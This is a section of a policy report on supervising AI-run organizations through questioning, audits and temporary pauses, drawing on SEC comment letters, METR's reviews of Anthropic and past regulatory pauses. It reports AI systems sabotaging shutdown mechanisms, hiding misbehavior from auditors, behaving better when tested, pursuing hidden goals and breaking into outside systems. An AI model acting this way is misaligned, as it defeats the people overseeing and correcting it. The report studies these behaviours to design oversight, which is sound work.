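Answering an SEC comment letter takes the time of a company's managers, lawyers and accountants. Gietzmann and Pettinicchio (2014), in *External Auditor Reassessment of Client Business Risk Following the Issuance of a Comment Letter by the SEC*, found that auditors charged clients more after a letter, apparently because they saw those clients as riskier.

The delay before publication is also a problem because insiders know about the questions before investors do. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016) found in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales* that insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock before the SEC published letters about revenue recognition (when a company may count a sale as income). Prices then drifted down by 1% to 5% over the 50 days after publication, and the fall was larger where insiders had sold more. The owner of an AI-run organization could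 similarly take advantage of a private inquiry to sell or to move assets out of reach.

Letters also take up staff time that the SEC needs for share offerings and mergers, which it has to review promptly because the deals are waiting. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) found that the letters on routine reports got worse when an unexpected rush of deal filings occupied the staff.

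The SEC (2025) says in its budget request that it reviews the filings of more than 7,400 companies, so the three-year rule implies at least 2,470 reviews a year. *The SEC's Fiscal 2026 Budget Proposal* (2025) describes a plan for about 4,100 full-time staff across the agency, 447 fewer than the year before. The number of letters has also fallen. The analyst Olga Usvyatsky, cited by Dunshee (2025) in *Disclosure Reviews*, counted 263 published reviews of periodic reports in the first four months of 2025, 20% fewer than in the same months of 2023 and 26% fewer than in 2024. EY found that the number of letters in the year to June 2025 was close to the 2022 level, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm summarizing EY's data, adds that fewer companies received one.

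*SEC Comment Letter Trends & Examples* (Morrison, 2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, a larger share of letters were about managers' discussion of results and the reporting of business segments, and a smaller share were about inventory and about profit measures outside the standard accounting rules.

Usvyatsky could not tell whether letters fell in early 2025 because the SEC's priorities changed or because staff started fewer reviews in late 2024, and neither explanation involves better filings. If a supervisor of AI-run organizations sends fewer letters one year, it should likewise check how many organizations it examined before concluding that drift has become rarer.

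### When an answer can replace an audit

In the worked example, 107 organizations have been flagged and 8 of them have drifted. Suppose that one round of questions costs $0.2 million per organization, counting both sides' time, and that 60% of the sound organizations but only 10% of the drifted ones can document a satisfactory explanation. These figures, like the others in the example, are assumptions.

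On average, about 59 sound organizations and 0.8 drifted ones would then satisfy the supervisor. The chance of drift in this group is 1.3%, below the 2.1% at which an audit becomes worthwhile, so the supervisor can skip auditing them. The chance among the other 47 is 15.4%. Questioning all 107 and auditing only those 47 is worth 3,463, compared with 3,212 for auditing all 107, and takes fewer than half as many audits.

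The advantage depends on how hard the questions are to answer falsely. With the assumed costs, an answer should cancel an audit only if a drifted organization is less than 27% as likely as a sound one to be able to give it. If 20% of drifted organizations could satisfy the supervisor instead of 10%, an organization that passed would still have a 2.6% chance of having drifted. Not auditing that group would reduce the total value to 3,023, which is worse than skipping the questions and auditing all 107. Good questions, unlike "Is everything in order?", therefore have answers that an honest organization can easily document and a dishonest one cannot easily fake.

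Speed also matters, because a drifted organization keeps doing damage while the letters go back and forth. If the assumed 900 of damage builds up evenly over a year, an exchange lasting the SEC's average of 48 days would allow about 118 of damage at each drifted organization, which is more than the questions save. The exchange must finish within about 20 days to be better than auditing everyone immediately. An AI-run organization should easily manage this, since its records are electronic and its agents can retrieve them in minutes.

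### What to ask an AI-run organization

SEC staff tie each comment to a particular statement in a filing. A supervisor should be just as specific and ask about one payment, one week of unusually few approvals or one batch of emails. The table gives examples for the three indicators from the report's first section.

| Indicator | Question | Records to request | What an enhanced audit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
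| Spending outside the approved purpose | Who or what approved this payment, and what did the organization receive for it? | Invoice, contract, the agent's log of the decision, the budget in force that day | Statements straight from the bank, and a search for other payments to the same recipient |
| Fewer decisions referred to humans | What changed in the week the rate fell? | Dated versions of the models, instructions and approval limits, and a list of decisions just under the limit | Rerunning old decisions on the earlier and current models, and checking whether human approvers read what they approved |
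| Complaints or blocked messages | How many people received this message, and where did their addresses come from? | All outgoing messages, the source of the address list, refunds | Interviews with recipients and data from the email provider |

The supervisor should send the questions to a named human responsible for the organization and require that person to sign the reply. If the agents draft the reply, the human should say so. Asking the agents directly is also worthwhile, as Luna's attendance lapse at Andon Market showed.

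In some respects an AI manager is easier to interview than a human one. If the organization has saved the model, its instructions, its memory and the data its tools returned, a supervisor can restore a copy of an agent as it was just before it made an odd payment. The supervisor can ask several copies, in different words, what they plan to do and why, then compare the answers. None of this alerts the agent still running the business. Because this depends on the saved files, the owner should require the organization to keep them from its first day.

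The answers are still weak evidence. When a model explains an earlier decision, it produces new text that may have little to do with what caused the decision. The Project Vend agent's claim to be human shows how wrong a model's statements about itself can be. A copy may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own safety case, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, raised a similar doubt in March about the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor should therefore use a model's answer mainly as a lead to check against records the model could not have written, such as bank statements.

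People around the organization may know things that no record contains. These people include the employees who take the agents' instructions, the humans who approve decisions, and customers and suppliers. Payment records at Andon Market, for example, would not have shown how much of the store its clerk was running.

### What an enhanced audit adds

An organization answering a letter chooses which records to cite, but in an enhanced audit the auditors can look for records that the organization did not know about or did not mention. A recent case at Anthropic suggests how much this matters.

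When Anthropic investigated whether its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The software agent that gathered the transcripts had missed some, and staff noticed the gap in August only because they were assembling records for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Nothing suggests that anyone had hidden it. Anthropic had searched carefully but without all the transcripts, so if someone had written earlier to ask about other incidents, it would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

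Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. An auditor of an AI-run organization could use the same design, since people cannot read years of agent logs. But Claude was examining other Claude models and may share their blind spots. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts and having people read some that neither model flagged.

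The value of any such search depends on the logs being genuine. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that auditors should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record its actions as carefully as any other critical security system. At an AI-run organization, this means the agents must not be able to edit or delete their own logs, and the supervisor, or someone else outside the organization, should receive copies as the agents create the logs.

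Access to a model's internal workings and training data also helps auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a reason to give auditors this access. Most owners of AI-run organizations rent their models from a developer and cannot grant it themselves, so a supervisor would have to arrange it with the developer in advance.

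### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the closest existing examples of an outside audit of AI. METR examined Anthropic's claims about its models rather than the conduct of an AI-run organization, but it faced many of the same obstacles.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

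Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed.

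An outside reader can check whether an argument supports its conclusion, and may accept the conclusion for quite different reasons. The reasons matter in practice. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise with the next model even if every safeguard stays in place. The reader can also check for errors. In May, while reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged that report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

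But a reviewer who sees only the company's own report is unlikely to find what the company overlooked, such as the fourth hacking incident. METR has had more access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) asked the company more than two dozen questions and received answers, much as SEC staff do.

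In November 2026, METR published an assessment, based on much deeper access, of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. Even with this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's reading of it.

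SEC staff have an easier task because they can compare a filing with accounting rules the company had to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies because nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

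An auditor of an AI-run organization can avoid part of this problem. The owner should write down the budget and the approval rules before the organization starts work, because an auditor cannot show a departure from instructions that nobody recorded. With those rules written down, there is a definite answer to whether a payment was within the budget or whether an agent asked for approval when it should have. Questions about what the models would do under different circumstances are as hard to answer as the ones METR faced. The worked example assumes that an audit finds 70% of real drift, but no one has measured whether any audit of an AI-run organization could do so.

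### When a question is a warning

One objection to starting with questions is that they warn an organization with something to hide, giving it time to delete files, agree on a story or behave well until the supervisor loses interest.

If concealment cut the audit's detection rate from 70% to 20%, the value of auditing all 107 flagged organizations in the example would fall from 3,212 to about 12, which is roughly break-even. If the supervisor has enough auditors for every flag, questioning first loses its advantage after even a small warning effect, once the detection rate falls from 70% to below about 66%.

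The likelihood of concealment depends on the AI systems involved. Rein finds that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that the incidents of 2026 left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours. But these are only the cases people found, so they would not include successful concealment. Rein also expects AI systems to get better at hiding misbehavior. Humans at the organization may hide things too, and an owner who profits from the drift has a strong reason to.

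The supervisor can remove most of the warning that a first question gives by securing the records before asking it, either through automatic copies or by requesting them from the bank and the email provider. A false answer is then strong evidence against the organization, because the supervisor can compare it with the records. The supervisor can also put some questions to restored copies of the agents without the organization knowing. If the supervisor cannot secure the records first and has a particular reason to suspect concealment, an unannounced audit is better than a letter.

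Sending every organization routine questions each year also helps, because a letter then reveals little about what the supervisor suspects. Every US public company similarly undergoes a review at least once every three years. The supervisor can also audit a few of the organizations that gave satisfactory answers. In the example, auditing six of the 60 that passed would lose about 27 on average. It would catch a drifted organization only about once in 18 attempts, so the supervisor would learn little in the short run. The main purpose is to keep organizations from assuming that a good answer rules out further scrutiny.

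### When flags outnumber auditors

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor can audit every organization that deserves it. Suppose instead, still using invented numbers, that the supervisor has only enough auditors for 40 audits. If the supervisor picks 40 of the 107 flagged organizations at random, the total value of the audits falls from 3,212 to about 1,200.

Questions are much more useful in this situation. If the supervisor questions all 107 organizations and uses the 40 audits on those that did not answer satisfactorily, the total value is about 2,960, more than twice as much. The questions now only need to show which organizations to audit first, so they no longer have to be good enough to clear anyone completely. Even if 20% of drifted organizations answered satisfactorily, the value would be about 2,630. The warning effect also matters less, because auditing at random without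 asking would be better only if the warning pushed the audit's detection rate below about 34%.

The auditors could instead do quicker audits of all 107 organizations. This beats 40 thorough audits only if the quick ones still catch more than about 28% of drifted organizations and wrongly accuse no more sound organizations than the thorough ones do. If detection falls in proportion to the time spent, to 26%, the quick audits are worth slightly less than the thorough ones, about 1,080. The two options are close enough that a supervisor could reasonably try both.

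These calculations also assume that the people reviewing the flags keep paying attention. Hospitals have found this hard when most alarms are false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms that were checked, 89% were false, compared with 93% of the flags in the drift example.

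False alarms appear to slow people's responses to later alarms. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed nurses at work and timed their reactions. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so busy shifts might explain some of the delay. Nurses may also have learned which alarms could wait.

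Reminders on a doctor's screen have a similar problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

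A supervisor's reviewers would get far fewer flags than nurses get alarms, and would have hours rather than seconds for each one, but they would be just as tempted to assume that the next flag is false. The finding about repeated reminders suggests preventing repeat flags. If a payment looked odd only because the supplier was new, the supervisor should record that explanation and adjust the indicator so that next month's payment to the same supplier does not raise another flag. Flags with a common cause, such as a model update at fifty organizations at once, should reach reviewers as one case.

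Software can do some of the first reading without getting tired, as it did in Anthropic's search. The supervisor should then test the software regularly with planted examples of drift, because software that wrongly dismisses flags does the same harm as a tired reviewer and may do it at every organization at once. The supervisor can also give the planted examples to human reviewers to check whether their attention is slipping.

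## Pausing an organization temporarily

An audit takes time, and a drifted organization can go on doing damage until the auditors report. A temporary pause stops some or all of an organization's activity for a limited time while the supervisor examines the evidence. The pause itself provides no evidence of whether the organization has drifted, so it is useful only alongside an audit or some other way of finding out. If the supervisor learns nothing before letting a drifted organization restart, the pause will only have delayed the damage.

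### What a pause is worth

Suppose that a drifted organization does 40% of its $900 million of damage before the audit ends, instead of none as in the earlier calculations. This share is an assumption, like the example's other numbers. A shutdown at the end of the audit now prevents only 540, and the value of auditing an organization with probability *p* of drift falls from 562*p* − 12 to:

310*p* − 12

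Now suppose that the supervisor pauses the organization during the audit, and that the pause costs 5 and stops all the damage. A shutdown afterwards again prevents the full 900, so the audit and the pause together are worth:

562*p* − 17

Adding a pause gains 252*p*, where *p* is the chance of drift, and costs 5. At a 7.5% chance of drift, the gain is about 19, so a pause is worth adding if it costs less than 19. Auditing all 107 flagged organizations is worth 1,196 without pauses and 2,677 with them, even though 99 of the 107 paused organizations are sound. The formulas include no benefit from a pause when the audit misses the drift, because those organizations will resume and do the damage anyway.

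For other inputs, a pause is worth at most *psdB*, where *d* is the share of the damage that would occur during the audit.

A pause also gives the supervisor a better option for organizations that look more suspicious. Without it, an audit is the best response only when the chance of drift is between 3.9% and 14.9%, because above that, shutting the organization down is better than waiting. With a pause, an audit is best from 3.0% to 24.6%. For example, 47 organizations could not explain their flags when questioned, and their chance of drift was 15.4%. Without the power to pause, the supervisor's best response, by a narrow margin, is to close all 47, although about 40 are sound. A supervisor who can pause and audit them first will close about five drifted organizations and, on average, fewer than one sound one.

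If damage builds up evenly over a year, a pause must last 146 days to prevent 40% of it, which is long for an audit. A shorter pause would prevent less damage but also cost less. At a 7.5% chance of drift, each day of pause prevents an expected $129,000 of damage, while a pause that costs $5 million over 146 days costs about $34,000 a day. The daily cost will probably rise, since customers who wait a week may leave after a month, so the supervisor should repeat the comparison as the pause goes on.

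### What stops and what continues

A cost of 5 is low for stopping a whole organization for nearly five months. If a complete stop costs 30 instead, it costs more than the 19 it is worth, and the supervisor would do better to let the organization keep working during the audit. But a partial pause that costs 5 and stops 90% of the damage is worth about 17, a net gain of 12. The supervisor should therefore look for the few activities that could do most of the damage and stop those.

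At an ordinary firm, these are probably new commitments, spending, and changes the agents make to themselves. The table gives a suggested treatment for each kind of activity.

| Activity | During the pause | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| New contracts, new hires and bulk messages | Stops | Agents may prepare drafts, but only a named human can send or sign them |
| Spending | Stops, apart from payments on an approved list | The bank enforces the list |
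| Changes to models, instructions, memory and permissions | Stops | The auditors receive a copy of everything as it was when the pause began |
| Payroll, rent and taxes | Continues | A human approves each payment against last month's |
| Safety services, such as alarms and equipment checks | Continues | A human or a simpler system takes over if the agent is itself under suspicion |
| Orders already paid for, refunds and customers' access to their own money or data | Continues | Agents act under human approval, or staff do the work by hand |

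The ban on self-modification protects the evidence as well as the public. Agents in an AI-run organization may be able to rewrite their own instructions, edit their memories or move to a newer model. If they do so during the audit, the auditors will be examining a different organization from the one that prompted the audit.

OpenAI ordered a partial pause in its AI development in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller tests. The rest of its work continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

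Stopping the wrong activity can be worse than stopping nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes the 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster. An engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town and set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An agent in an AI-run organization may also prevent harm through work that nobody thinks of as a safety service, such as reordering supplies for a clinic. The owner should identify these agents before the organization starts work, because there will be little time to do it on the day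 of a pause.

The supervisor should also enforce the pause from outside the organization. Perez notes that a model's request to send an email has no effect until the program that holds the email account carries it out. Revoking the program's password, or telling the bank to refuse payments, will therefore work whatever the model does. Telling the agents to stop is less reliable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, but the rate was still about 16% in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, which is too high for a supervisor to rely on an instruction alone.

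### Who orders a pause and what ends it

The owner or board of an AI-run organization can usually pause it at any time, but a regulator needs legal authority. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

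Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a firm using such a system must suspend it if the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk. This rule could fail in an AI-run organization, because the organization whose conduct is in doubt would decide whether to suspend the system, and its AI systems might be making that judgment. Someone outside the organization therefore needs the power to order a pause.

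The person who first notices a problem may have no authority to stop the work. California addressed this after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery in Richmond. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An AI-run organization could adopt a similar rule that lets any employee, supplier or customer ask for a pause and requires a human on duty to answer within the hour.

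The person on duty also needs to know how much evidence justifies a pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert that OpenAI received on June 27, 2026, during a test of its models' hacking skills. Responders found that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, about 700 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff may have seen many false alarms, and hindsight makes their decision look worse than it did then. But pausing a test does little harm, so they could have done it without being at all sure that something was wrong. A written rule that certain events automatically pause a test would have spared them the decision.

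Pause orders also need authentication. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A competitor or thief could do the same to a whole organization if its agents obeyed anyone who sounded like the supervisor.

A pause should have an end date as well as conditions for ending it sooner. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order without going to court first if a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems should identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. They should also state the conditions for resuming and name who can certify that the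 organization has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and require an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

Aviation regulators use conditions alone to decide when a pause ends. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. The order set no end date, and airlines could fly the plane again once they had modified the battery by an approved method, even though the accident investigation was still open. This works well when the problem is known and someone has to fix it. A flagged organization may have nothing to fix, so a condition such as "until the organization proves it has not drifted" could keep it closed forever. It would be better to end the pause when a defined audit is complete.

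The US government published no conditions for its restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026. On June 12, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the related Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It trained a classifier (a filter for dangerous requests) that blocked the method, and the models returned in stages, ending with worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1. Perez argues that rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return. The staged return is a useful precedent for an AI-run organization, which could regain its spending limits one at a time while auditors watch how it uses them.

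The supervisor should also decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. In the worked example, an organization whose audit produces no result still has a 7.5% chance of drift. That is too low to justify closing it, and each further day of pause costs money, so it should reopen. At a 15.4% chance of drift, closing an organization is better than releasing it unexamined, so the pause should continue until a named person decides.

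If a paused organization always reopens at the deadline, it gains by handing over its records slowly, but if the pause always continues past the deadline, a slow supervisor can keep the organization closed longer than necessary. The supervisor can avoid both problems by extending the deadline only by the time auditors spend waiting for records they have requested from the organization.

### How agent software handles a pause

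Much of the software that runs AI agents already has a pause function, but pausing usually leaves some work running. Temporal, for example, is a platform for running long, multi-step processes called workflows. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* explains that a pause applies to one running workflow. Other workflows it started continue, and so do steps already under way, such as a payment in progress. Scheduled jobs still start on time. Deadlines also keep running, so a workflow can time out while it is paused.

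Other systems may not detect a pause. According to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, an operator can pause a single step of a workflow, but the workflow cannot detect this. If an auditor freezes a purchase, the workflow might therefore handle it as a slow purchase and try another supplier, if its instructions allow. A paused workflow also rejects queries about its state, so a supervisor should copy whatever the auditors need before pausing it.

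Pausing a workflow in Hatchet, a service that runs background tasks, holds back new runs but lets those already started finish. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows* warns that the new runs wait in a queue until the pause ends or their time limit expires. An AI-run shop that resumed after a month could send out a month of orders at once, or lose some without anyone noticing.

Resuming can also cause errors. LangGraph, a tool from the company LangChain for building agents, saves an agent's state when it pauses. On resuming, it reruns the whole step in which the pause occurred, according to LangChain's *Add human-in-the-loop*. If the step sent an invoice before the pause, the agent could send it again. LangChain therefore recommends putting the pause at the start of a step or in a step of its own.

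Products differ on what happens if nobody responds to a pause. In LangChain, a paused agent waits indefinitely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent resumes when a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. That may be convenient for a routine approval, but it would be dangerous during an audit, because a frozen payment would go through if the auditors were late. The supervisor should check these settings in every product the organization uses.

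Microsoft's kill switch for agents cancels their work instead of pausing it. According to Microsoft's *Kill Switch and Rate Limiting*, the public preview reverses an agent's unfinished steps, and only the enterprise edition can hand them to a substitute agent. Reversal is a sensible default for software, where an engineer can try again later, but it suits an organization less well if the unfinished step is a delivery that a customer is waiting for.

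Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* also ranks incidents by severity. If an agent is causing harm, the operator should stop it immediately, cut its network access and preserve its logs. If the agent has got around a policy but may not have done any harm, the operator should disable the affected tool or rule, or switch the agent to read-only mode. For odd behavior without confirmed harm, Microsoft recommends only recording the problem, correcting the rule and scheduling a fix. Most weak signs of drift would fall into this last class, so a supervisor who follows the guide would not pause anything. Disabling one tool or switching an agent to read-only mode is a small enough disruption to try at this stage too, as long as the other agents can keep working.

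An AI-run organization may use several such products, along with models and servers that belong to different companies. Perez identifies at least six places to halt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and finds that none of them stops everything. Blocking the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and shutting down the server that runs the agent's program does not stop someone from starting the program elsewhere. No halt can recall a message that an agent has already sent.

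The owner should therefore keep a list of what each agent depends on, what depends on it, and how those systems behave if the agent stops. The surest way to check the list is to rehearse a pause on a quiet day. A rehearsal will also give a realistic estimate of the loss from pausing, which the worked example assumes to be 5.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The US government's pause of a COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 is a good example of acting on a faint signal. On April 13, the CDC and FDA (2021) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare and severe blood clot in people who had received it. Health workers had given more than 6.8 million doses by then, so the reported rate was less than one in a million.

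Besides investigating the clots, officials wanted to use the pause to alert the public and let doctors learn about the condition, The Hospitalist reported. The CDC's meeting on April 14 ended without a decision, and the FDA (2021) gave April 23 as the date of the next one. On that day, the agencies lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning about the clots.

The pause did fairly little direct harm because two other vaccines were available in the United States. Its indirect harm is harder to establish, and studies disagree on whether it damaged public confidence in vaccines. Daily vaccinations in the United States began to fall at about the same time, but the pause may not have been the cause, because many of the people keenest to get a dose had already had one. Hiding the six cases might have done more harm than the pause once they became public. The vaccination figures alone cannot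 rule out either possibility.

The agencies knew which condition to look for, and doctors could recognize it in individual patients, so ten days of looking was likely to produce useful evidence. A supervisor of AI-run organizations may lack these advantages, and ten days of looking for an unknown kind of drift might turn up nothing useful.

### China's stock-market halts

China's experience in January 2016 shows that the prospect of a pause can make people act faster. On January 1, regulators introduced automatic marketwide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. A 5% move in the main share index from the previous day's close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the day. The Finnish research institute BOFIT (2016) noted that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

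*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) gives the times of the trading halts. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the 7% limit closed the market at 1:33 p.m. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened, and the second came at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule starting the next day. "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect," a spokesman for the securities regulator said, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

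Economists call it the "magnet effect" when traders rush to sell as a trading halt approaches, because they fear being unable to sell later, and so help to trigger it. Jian and colleagues tested for this effect with second-by-second data. As the index neared a limit, the probability of a further fall and ordinary volatility changed little, but sudden price jumps became more likely, and demand to trade rose while the supply of offers did not. In an earlier period without the halt rule, when the index also made a large move, its distance from where the limit would have been had no such effect on jumps. Jian and colleagues conclude that the nearby limit made a halt more likely.

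Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. Other research on the same four days has found no magnet effect, and studies of other markets have had mixed results. Four trading days are also very little data, so a magnet effect in China is plausible but unsettled.

Another weakness of the 15-minute halt was that nobody used it to find anything out. Traders returned with the same information and less time before the next halt. In Quartz's *China scraps its broken stock market circuit breaker*, the economist Christopher Balding said that a pause at 5% merely gave everyone time to place their sell orders.

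A similar rush could occur at an AI-run organization. If customers hear that a pause is likely, they may withdraw their money, and suppliers may demand payment in advance. The agents might sign contracts early to meet their targets before the spending limit takes effect. All of this could happen even if the organization has not drifted. The risk of a rush is a reason to start a pause without notice, protect customers' access to their money, and have the auditors ready before it begins.

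### The Boeing 737 MAX

By contrast, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety directive on November 7 and let the planes keep flying, according to FlightGlobal. The directive pointed crews to existing procedures for cases in which the aircraft pushed its own nose down (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). It did not mention MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in the accident (Aerospace America, 2019).

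An FAA risk analysis completed on December 3 forecast as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if the problem remained uncorrected. The agency also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the model on March 11, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13.

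In its defense, the FAA said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Fifteen crashes over several decades of service is about one every two or three years, so an official who expected a fix within months might have thought it would arrive before the next crash. But that reasoning means accepting a substantial chance of killing everyone on board an airliner, and it depends on the assumption about crews. A later National Academies review found gaps in the FAA's risk method, including insufficient training and expertise, and made 13 recommendations, as FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* reports.

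Grounding the plane in November would have looked expensive. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved the changes and new pilot training. If the FAA had grounded the plane after the first crash, much of that work could have begun four months sooner, so the additional cost would probably have been much less than that of a 20-month grounding. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the first crash might have had a cause that did not affect other planes, but the FAA already suspected a problem common to the whole model.

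The directive asked pilots to compensate for a fault while the planes stayed in service. The equivalent at an AI-run organization is telling the people who approve the agents' decisions to be more careful. That takes almost no effort, but it works only if those people can recognize the problem and act in time. The supervisor should test whether they can. If they cannot, stopping the activity is the safer temporary measure.

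### When a pause is not cheap

The worked example assumes that a pause causes a one-time loss of 5, after which the organization carries on as before. Some losses continue after the pause ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court criticized the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced that order with a second one to the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. One estimate puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs, though it is hard to separate the effects of the moratorium from those of the spill.

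Pausing an AI-run organization may cause losses that are hard to see from outside. A laboratory could lose a year's cell cultures, and a farm could miss the planting season. The supervisor should ask about such losses before ordering the pause, and exempt the work that would suffer them if the risk from drift there is small. But the supervisor should check the answer independently, since a drifted organization would have good reason to claim that none of its work can be stopped.

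Competition adds to the drawbacks of a pause. According to Anthropic, other public models had comparable abilities when it withdrew its own in June 2026. Customers could switch to those models, and some of any danger the withdrawal was meant to prevent could move with them. Anthropic's safety policy reflects the same concern. As Perez describes it, the policy commits the company to delay development as needed in only two of the three scenarios it considers for its competitors.

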